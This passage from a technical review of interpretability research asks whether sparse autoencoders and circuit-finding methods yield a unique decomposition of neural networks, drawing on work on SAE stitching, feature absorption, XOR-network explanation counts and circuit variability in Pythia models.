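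Wang and colleagues write that ordering "effectively selects a canonical basis", but they also warn that imposing the wrong order can suppress other equally valid bases. If other bases are equally valid, the chosen one would be canonical only in the sense that everyone who uses the ordering rule gets it.

### The example of principal component analysis

PCA shows that a rule can make runs agree perfectly whether or not the data have a matching structure. Fel and colleagues describe PCA and SAEs as the same reconstruction problem under different constraints. A linear autoencoder with fewer latents than dimensions, trained only to reconstruct, finds the best subspace but can describe it with any set of axes. PCA requires the axes to be at right angles and orders them by how much the data vary along each. These rules leave one answer, apart from the sign of each axis, unless the data vary equally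 along two axes.

Suppose the data come from two independent sources of equal strength, one pointing at 0 degrees and the other at 60 degrees. PCA returns axes at 30 and 120 degrees, neither of which is a source direction. Every run returns these same axes, because the variance is three times as large along the first as along the second. If the sources had been at right angles and of unequal strength, PCA would have found both of them, and the runs would have agreed just as perfectly.

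In the first case, the PCA axes still summarise the data efficiently, and two laboratories that use them can compare results. But a researcher who removed the component at 30 degrees, thinking it was one of the sources, would disturb both sources.

### Telling discovery from convention

Plotting agreement between runs throughout training, from different starting points, shows whether the runs converge or never move apart. This check revealed the problem with archetypal SAEs. It can't detect when agreement comes from a convention like PCA's, because an optimiser can converge on the axes at 30 and 120 degrees from any starting point.

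Researchers can also test a method on data that lack the structure it is supposed to find. PCA would give stable axes on random Gaussian data with the same overall variation as a layer's activations, although such data have no sparse features. If runs of a constrained SAE also agreed on such data, their agreement on a language model would be little evidence that the method had found real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a related test by training ordinary TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, and the SAEs' stability collapsed, as it should. Their pooled dictionary would need the same test, because it favours features that had already reappeared in other runs.

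Synthetic data can show what happens when a rule is wrong. To test an ordered SAE, one could plant features that are equally common and equally strong, so there is no order to find. To test an archetypal SAE, one could plant directions outside the hull of the cluster centres. If runs agreed closely but recovered the planted features poorly, their agreement would reflect a convention imposed by the rule. Nelson and colleagues made their second synthetic dataset harder by clustering the true directions, and the full iSAE's dictionary similarity fell from 0.999 to 0.93. This drop makes it less likely that the rule produces agreement automatically.

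On a real network, the best evidence for a single correct decomposition would be different rules leading to the same parts. If archetypal and ordered SAEs, started independently, found the same vector, neither rule alone could explain the match. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of five types of SAE on Llama is discouraging because decoder vectors matched poorly across types, even when they described the same shapes.

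Researchers can also compare what the parts do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have high cosine similarity and how many have the same effect on the model's output. On DINOv2, the share with the same effect rises from layer 6 to layer 11. Comparing effects can catch false matches, but two runs that follow the same convention would also pass this test.

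Tests against outside standards avoid this problem. Nelson and colleagues ran their Pythia SAEs through SAEBench, which includes tests of whether latents capture concepts chosen in advance and whether removing a latent affects only the intended concept. The SAE with signed activations alone had the highest agreement between runs but scored lowest on both tests. Its gap from plain TopK was small on the first (0.906 against 0.909) and larger on the second (0.031 against 0.043).

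## Dictionaries of different sizes

The methods above aim to remove differences caused by the seed, but dictionary size also causes differences. Researchers have to choose the size because nobody knows how many features a layer has. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on one layer of a small language model and found that a single latent in a small dictionary often became several in a larger one.

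If a canonical set of features exists, one might expect larger dictionaries to add the missing features and then stop changing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

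Their first method, SAE stitching, relies on the fact that an SAE's reconstruction is a sum. A researcher can take one latent from a larger SAE, with its encoder and decoder vectors, and add its contribution $v = z_i d_i$ to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. If $e$ is the error the smaller SAE had left, the squared error changes by

$$\lVert e - v\rVert^2 - \lVert e\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,e\cdot v$$

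Averaged over many inputs, the change in error is negative when the smaller SAE's reconstruction lacked more than half of what the latent contributes. If the reconstruction already contained that information, the new one contains it twice and the error rises.

Leask and Bussmann had reported the first results in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They inserted the latents of the 1,536-latent SAE into the 768-latent SAE one at a time, and sorted these latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE.

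| Best cosine with the smaller SAE | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

So about 43% of the larger dictionary was novel, including the "make sure" latent mentioned earlier. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, which closed roughly half of the gap between the two SAEs.

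The exact share depends on the threshold, which *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* calls somewhat arbitrary. The threshold was near 0.4 for the Gemma SAEs. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error.

Reconstruction latents mostly have to replace old latents rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose cosine similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. They moved gradually from the 768-latent SAE to the 12,288-latent one, through the three sizes in between, by adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups.

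Stitching is evidence against completeness, because it finds information in larger SAEs that smaller ones lack. It doesn't show that every possible dictionary is incomplete. It also doesn't test whether different seeds produce different dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7.

### Decomposing the decoder vectors

To test whether latents are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. It approximates each decoder vector $d_i$ as a sum of a few meta-latent vectors $m_j$:

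$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j a_{ij}\,m_j$$

The meta-SAE was trained on all the decoder vectors of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each vector, and explained 55% of the variance in the vectors.

Many of the parts made sense. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby split into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

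The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's vector with the closest vector from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore roughly combinations of latents in a small one. This is evidence that latents are not indivisible, but it doesn't show whether a dictionary is complete or whether SAEs trained from different seeds agree.

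One objection is that a meta-SAE may impose its own structure, since it returns a sparse sum for any vectors it receives. Chance alone can't easily explain the 55%, because the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of a random vector in 768 dimensions. Training the directions would raise the 5% somewhat. Decoder vectors are also concentrated in certain directions, so a fairer control would use random vectors with the same spread as the decoder vectors.

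The objection is stronger when applied to the particular parts a meta-SAE finds. Those parts depend on the meta-SAE's size, and one with 49,152 meta-latents could have a separate meta-latent for every decoder vector, leaving every latent undivided. Some parts also look like associations from the training text, such as Californian cities, which are one part of the latent for the Android operating system. Meta-SAEs therefore show that latents can be divided, but they don't show that the resulting parts are the network's basic units.

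### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Leask and Bussmann's GPT-2 SAEs give a simple example of feature splitting. The 768-latent SAE has a single latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday vector lies close to the average of the single-day vectors, according to the discussion under *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*.

In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs that fit it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE in which one latent fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a separate latent fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about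 as much of that direction.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model relied on this. Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. After they took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent's vector, removing the latent had no significant effect.

Sparsity causes absorption, much as in Dorrell's example of dogs and labradors, because one merged latent for "short" can replace two separate latents. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and no choice of size or sparsity removed it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that absorption grows as SAEs become wider and sparser.

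Not every method depends on size in this way: VPD used about the same number of parts however many were available.

### Whether splitting comes to an end

Peng and colleagues argue that atomic features may exist and that splitting is an intermediate stage before larger SAEs learn them. Suppose a layer represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" as three directions, and every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. An SAE with one latent available for these directions will learn a general pet latent. With two, it will learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so the general latent disappears. With three, it can learn each direction separately, and the general latent returns.

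They looked for this pattern in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For one of the models, the 512-latent SAE had a latent for the initial letter "a" that caught 96% of the test cases starting with "ab". At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent caught only 24%, because a narrower latent activated instead. At 131,072, it caught 95%, even though the SAE also had a separate "ab" latent.

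However, the larger SAEs also had more active latents, 128 at the largest size against 32 at the smallest. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents in the smaller SAEs to match, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from sparsity limits that are too tight. This could also apply to Leask and colleagues' SAEs on GPT-2, which had between 35 and 44 active latents at every size. Adding latents without letting more of them be active would allow these SAEs to represent more combinations, but wouldn't push them to represent the parts separately.

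Peng and colleagues also found that about 70% of the decoder vectors in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. This is compatible with the stitching results, because Leask and colleagues were measuring how much of a larger dictionary is new. A dictionary of 131,072 latents can keep 70% of a small dictionary, about 2,900 latents, and still contain some 128,000 others.

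Even in their theory, hierarchies leave some freedom. Let $p$ be the "pet" direction and $q$ the "dog" direction. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_p\,p + z_q\,q = (z_p + \lambda z_q)\,p + z_q\,(q - \lambda p)$$

Both sides use two latents, and corresponding latents are active on the same inputs, but the vector for "dog" differs. The data therefore determine when each feature is active but not its exact direction. Comparing decoder vectors could suggest that two SAEs had found different features even if they had found the same ones.

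The evidence comes only from embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the predictions next on a language model's internal activations, where most of the disagreements between SAEs have appeared.

### Nested dictionaries

If features come in levels, a canonical description might be a hierarchy rather than a flat list. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to learn several levels at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained them on Gemma-2-2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The loss works like that of the ordered SAEs described earlier, but with only five equally weighted cut-offs, at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

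This discourages absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one no longer fired on it. In a nested SAE, the early latents must also reconstruct the input without the later ones, so a general latent that didn't fire on "Lily" would leave an error at the smaller sizes. The nested SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent that still fired on the name.

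On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The nested SAE needed one latent for each first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, slightly less than BatchTopK's 72%. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the decoder vectors of a nested SAE and 55% in those of an ordinary SAE, so the meta-SAE test responds to differences between dictionaries.

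These results show that a large dictionary doesn't have to cause absorption. They don't establish that the hierarchy is canonical, because researchers choose the level sizes. Bussmann and colleagues tried three, five and ten levels and found trade-offs rather than one correct number. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly but made the reconstructions less useful to the model and the latents harder to explain.

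### Measuring the right level of detail

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. When they used single latents to detect concepts in eight datasets, the effect of size varied from one dataset to another. Larger SAEs tended to be worse at removing one concept without disturbing others, though not every increase in size made them worse. The useful level of detail can vary even for one concept. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l, and point out that either the pair or a single latent might be more useful, depending on context.

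Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, make this choice explicit. They want an SAE's latents to be atomic interpretable units that ideally correspond one-to-one with the concepts a researcher wants to explain. An SAE with too few latents must omit or mix concepts, while one with too many will have idle or duplicate latents. The right number depends on the level of detail the researcher chooses. "Atomic" here means only that the explanation doesn't divide the unit further, even if the unit could be divided.

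They evaluated more than 600 SAEs. A language model received a description of a latent and ranked three texts by how strongly it expected each to activate the latent. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Chance is 16.7%. The gap is small, but it appeared in about two thirds of the SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs also showed it.

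The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates. In one SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either vector to a set of prompts usually made the same next word more likely. These latents resemble the duplicates that spare latents produced in synthetic data, except that each responds to a different context.

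By Zhang and Wang's criteria, latents with mixed meanings suggest that a dictionary is too small, and duplicate latents suggest that it is too large. Both problems were more common among the dominant latents, so changing the dictionary's size is unlikely to fix both. Their tests can find these problems but can't determine the right number of concepts for a real language model.

### Levels of description and rival descriptions

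Descriptions at different levels of detail can all be true, as with "it is a weekday" and "it is Monday." Grouping the latents for individual weekdays recovers the broader weekday latent. Most feature splitting is of this kind, so it is evidence against a single flat list of features, but not against a single hierarchy.

Merging latents can't turn one description into a rival description at the same level. In the tilings of the week described earlier, for example, if one SAE pairs Monday with Tuesday and another pairs Tuesday with Wednesday, merging latents from one can't produce the latents of the other, even if the dictionaries are the same size.

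Some dictionaries of different sizes imply incompatible structures in the network. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, three latents for colours and three for shapes describe the same inputs as nine latents for combinations. But if the network represents each combination by adding a colour direction to a shape direction, the nine resulting vectors span only five dimensions, whereas nine unrelated directions would span nine. Changing red to blue would also have the same effect on a circle as on a square. Researchers can therefore test which account fits the network.

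Absorption also makes dictionaries differ on whether a feature is present. Two dictionaries can give the same reconstruction even if the "starts with S" latent fires on "short" in only one of them. Chanin and colleagues' experiment favours the dictionary in which it fires, because the model used the S direction for "short" as well.

Zhang and Wang describe Leask and colleagues' results as evidence against uniqueness as well as completeness and indivisibility. That is right if a canonical set has to be the same at every dictionary size, but the results don't show that the network has rival descriptions at any one level. To test whether a hierarchy is unique, researchers would have to train nested SAEs with different seeds and level sizes, and check whether the same broad and narrow features reappear with the same relations between them.

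## Every explanation of a tiny XOR network, counted

When two SAEs disagree, one may have missed the best dictionary, and this is hard to rule out in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by explaining networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, without errors.

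A full explanation of this network must state which logical steps it takes and which neurons carry them out. One formula for XOR computes whether at least one input is true (OR) and whether both are (AND), then checks that the first holds and the second doesn't. Another computes whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then checks whether either holds. Méloux and colleagues count 56 formulas for XOR with up to three levels of AND, OR and negation.

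### Finding a circuit or placing an algorithm

Researchers can start with a mechanism's location or with its algorithm. In the first approach, they look for a circuit that reproduces the full network's answers on its own, then interpret its neurons. The circuit error, which is zero for a perfect circuit, measures how much the circuit's answers differ from the full network's when everything outside the circuit is removed.

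Méloux and colleagues interpret a perfect circuit by assigning a logic gate to each of its neurons. The assignment is consistent if each neuron's activations for "true" never overlap with its activations for "false". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.9 when only one is true and 1.8 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we draw the line between false and true somewhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and AND if we draw it somewhere from 0.9 to 1.8. Both labels are consistent, and the choice between them affects which gates the neurons in the next layer can be assigned.

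Researchers who begin with the algorithm choose a formula and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They test each choice of neurons with interchange interventions, running the network on one input but giving some neurons the activations they had on another.

Suppose we want to test whether a certain neuron carries the AND step of the first formula. When both inputs are true, OR and AND are both true, so the answer is false. We replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when only the first input is true. In the formula, the same swap makes AND false and leaves OR true, so the answer becomes true. If the neuron carries AND, the network's output should also become true.

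Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. For a variable $v$ placed on a set of neurons $N$, with inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{x,x'}\left[\,\text{network}(x;\,N \leftarrow N(x')) = \text{algorithm}(x;\,v \leftarrow v(x'))\,\right]$$

Perfect causal alignment means an IIA of 1 for every variable. This is stricter than a consistent mapping, because a neuron could track AND perfectly without affecting the output.

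### The counts

Neither strategy gave a single answer. Starting with the location, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each and 45,543 in total. An illustration in the paper gives only 25, but the average and total in the text agree. Starting with the algorithm, they tested just two formulas and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula.

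In a second XOR network, only four of the 56 formulas fit, so the tests do exclude most algorithms. The large totals come mainly from small ambiguities that multiply. If a researcher could choose among three gates for each of the six hidden neurons, a single circuit would already have $3^6 = 729$ interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues then trained networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer on various logic gates. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 at the smallest size to 910,000 at the largest, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit totals are lower bounds because this search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

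Making a network compute more gates at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change up to six. This is presumably because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models are much larger than these networks and also perform many more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects on their number of explanations.

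Noise in the training inputs reduced the number of perfect circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, and it had little effect on the number of placements. Méloux and colleagues also varied how low the loss had to fall before training stopped, in case the ambiguity came from imperfectly trained networks. They concluded that training could reduce the number of explanations but was unlikely to remove the ambiguity.

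The researchers also tested one larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers have up to 784 units, but it ends in a small block with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Keeping everything before this block leaves its inputs unchanged, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. This is limited evidence about larger networks, since all the counted alternatives lie in a block about as small as the XOR network. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats the XOR result as one reason to doubt that a circuit found in such a model identifies the mechanism uniquely.

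### Whether stricter tests would leave one explanation

The counts show that these tests don't determine a unique explanation, but that doesn't mean the network has thousands of mechanisms. The tests may be too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that many incompatible explanations of random networks, which have learned nothing, also pass these tests.

Some of the 85 circuits may also differ in unimportant ways. A perfect circuit doesn't have to be minimal, so adding a neuron that always outputs zero gives another perfect circuit. Accepting only the smallest circuits would exclude such additions, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

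Two toy networks show what minimality and other strict tests can do. The first, from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts, whose values it combines with XOR. The first part copies $x_2$, and the second and third both copy $x_1$. The fourth and fifth each compute the XOR of the two inputs, and the sixth computes the XOR of $x_2$ with itself, which is always zero.

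The second and third parts cancel, as do the fourth and fifth, so the network's output always equals $x_2$. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 give the right output. In five of these, no part or group of parts can be removed without making the output wrong: the first part alone, and the four pairs that join the second or third part with the fourth or fifth. The first part alone is the only circuit of the smallest size.

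The second network, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, has one input. Parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is A OR B. Either part alone gives the right answer, and so do both together. Requiring a minimal circuit leaves two candidates, A alone and B alone, and we can't choose between them by simplicity because they are identical.

VPD's stricter test requires that any combination of parts outside the circuit can be removed. In the six-part network, the first part alone fails this test, because removing only the second part would leave the third with nothing to cancel it. The smallest circuit that passes consists of the first five parts. In the two-copy network, A and B each still pass.

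Hadad and colleagues propose a different requirement, that the circuit keep working when the parts outside it take the values they would have on another input. In the two-copy network, A alone now fails, because the output becomes true when the input is false but B has its value from a true input. Only A and B together pass. But in the six-part network, the first part alone passes, because the other parts cancel out regardless of which input their values come from.

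| Test | Six-part network | Two-copy network |
|---|---|---|
| Right output when the other parts are removed | 16 circuits | 3 circuits |
| Also, no part or group of parts is dispensable | 5 circuits | 2 circuits |
| Also, as few parts as possible | First part | A, or B |
| Smallest circuit that works when any combination of the other parts is removed | First five parts | A, or B |
| Smallest circuit that works when the other parts have values from another input | First part | A and B together |

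A strict test can therefore leave a single explanation, but in the six-part network, two strict tests each leave a different one. In the two-copy network, only the whole network passes the last test. A circuit that leaves nothing out passes every test of this kind, so a strict enough test may leave only a circuit too large to explain anything.

Strict tests eliminate circuits that researchers find in practice. Hadad and colleagues used software that can prove how a network behaves over a continuous range of inputs. On standard vision models, they found that even infinitesimal changes could make circuits chosen by ordinary sampling disagree with the full network. Their own method produced circuits that were proven to avoid this.

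Testing explanations on unseen inputs wouldn't help much with the XOR network. It has only four noiseless inputs, and the original tests cover them all. One could try an input of 0.5, but a logical formula makes no prediction about it.

Using more interventions is more promising. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass them all perfectly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this to distinguishing two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

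Still, the 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed every interchange intervention. These interventions swap only the neurons in the placement being tested, so they don't test whether the remaining neurons implement a competing algorithm.

### A pragmatic answer and a stricter one

Méloux and colleagues describe two responses. The pragmatic one is to accept several explanations as long as each serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. They mention a dispute over a method for locating variables. Critics said the method could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

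A purpose can also rule out explanations. In the two-copy network, an explanation that covers only copy A is enough to predict the output but not to disable the network, because copy B can still compute the output without A.

The stricter response is to require an explanation to account for every state of the network, including the states of the parts it leaves out. A researcher who excludes a neuron would have to justify the exclusion with causal tests. Méloux and colleagues think this could help, but they leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable.

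*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines elements of both. Researchers may choose what to explain and what kinds of explanation to allow, but after that, which explanation fits best is a matter of fact. If several fit equally well, researchers should report the whole set. For the two-copy network under the original test, they should report that either pathway is enough rather than pick one.

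### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The number of explanations also depends on how freely an algorithm's variables can be matched to the network. In the XOR experiments, each variable had to be matched to whole neurons. That requirement is too restrictive if networks store information in directions or more complicated shapes. Many researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

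*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof also requires that there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text, and that different inputs always produce different activations. Every layer must be able to lead to every output, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

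The result is possible partly because different inputs must produce different activations and every output must be reachable. An unrestricted map can therefore treat each input separately. After a swap, it can send the modified values to whatever activation produces the output that the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. It resembles the imaginary lookup table that VPD's ablation requirement was designed to exclude.

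They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their main language task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names, then chooses one. With a flexible neural network as the map, IIA reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

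IIA was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data. Testing on unseen inputs can therefore expose a map that has memorised its examples, but it doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will pass.

Restricting maps to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. Their intuition favours linear maps in the language experiment, but they say they can't justify it formally.

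### Comparing interpretations by equivalence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Sun and Toneva propose a way to avoid choosing one explanation. They ask whether two models share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to state what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

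Nobody can list all these networks, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation intact. They then measure how similar the models' internal representations are by how well a linear function can turn one into the other. If a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, the two probably share an interpretation. A score called congruity is near 1 in that case, and near 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

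They tested the score on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built networks for six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks that used the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related. On a name-completion task like Sutter and colleagues', congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families.

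This approach could merge explanations that differ only in unimportant details, such as an idle neuron. But it wouldn't merge all the explanations of the XOR network, because two formulas are equivalent only if they fit all the same networks, and fitting this one doesn't establish that. Researchers also need a circuit to determine which components they can safely change, so if a model has several valid circuits, the result may depend on which one they use. And if any alignment map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly every algorithm for a task is equivalent to every other.

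### Plural and conflicting explanations

Philosophers of science have long accepted that one phenomenon can have several good explanations. These often answer different questions or simplify in different ways, so they don't compete. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns of activity, which describe a network at different scales. The weekday latent and the separate latents for Monday and Tuesday are likewise compatible explanations.

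Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicting explanations of how this network computes this function. They fixed that question and the kind of answer they would accept, then counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Someone who hopes for one correct decomposition can accept any number of compatible explanations, but not conflicting ones that are equally well supported.

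Some of these conflicts are only apparent. "A carries the answer" and "B carries the answer" are both true of the two-copy network, and they conflict only if each is taken to mean that the other part does nothing. The neuron with activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.8 is more accurately described as counting how many inputs are true. It can't be both an OR gate and an AND gate under a single true-or-false reading, but both labels follow from the count. The rule that every neuron must be a logic gate excludes this description.

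Other conflicts may be harder to remove. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they weren't just different names for one mechanism. Evidence may never settle some choices. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same results in every experiment.

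## Different circuits for one task in language models

An exhaustive count like the one for the XOR network isn't possible in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits for one task many times and test whether they are interchangeable. If the circuits differ, the model may have a single mechanism that each search captures with different errors, or several redundant mechanisms, of which each search finds only some. The circuits may also support incompatible explanations.

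### How near-ties decide what a circuit contains

ACDC, a widely used extraction method, treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feedforward blocks, and an edge means that one node's output is part of another's input. ACDC runs the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the task. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold, ACDC removes that edge for the rest of the search.

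Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and edges A and B carry the same information, so the model needs only one of them. On one set of prompts, removing A changes the predictions by 0.0009, so ACDC drops A and must then keep B, the only remaining source of the information. On another set, removing A changes the predictions by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps A and can then drop B. The two circuits have no edge in common, even though the effect of removing A differs by only 0.0002 between the two sets.

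The order of the tests can also change which circuit is found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC tested the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so their order has no meaning. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

The measurements are also noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies greatly between inputs, and that small changes in data or settings produce very different circuits.

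### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word and ten other words, and then repeated the first five. The model had to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. With five Pythia models and three sets of prompts per condition, the experiment produced 75 circuits.

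The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. Transfer efficiency, in the last column, measures how well edges found in only one condition work in the others.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
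| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

An overlap of 0.366 means that two circuits of equal size share a little over half their edges. Repeated extractions from one band differed almost as much as extractions from different bands, so the differences between bands are weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from a band.

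To calculate transfer efficiency, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the condition they came from and by 73 points in the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point.

The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters, and adding the edges found in only one condition then made almost no difference. So the edges found in only one condition seem to perform a function that more widely shared edges can also perform, as in the example of A and B.

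Whole circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached 72% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

They also tested the full model with interchange interventions, swapping its internal state just before the answer between prompts. In models above 70M parameters, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is evidence that the model represents the answer the same way for rare and common words, though it doesn't show that every earlier step is the same.

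### A control with two planted rules

Transfer tests would be uninformative if they always showed circuits to be interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue word meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorised table instead.

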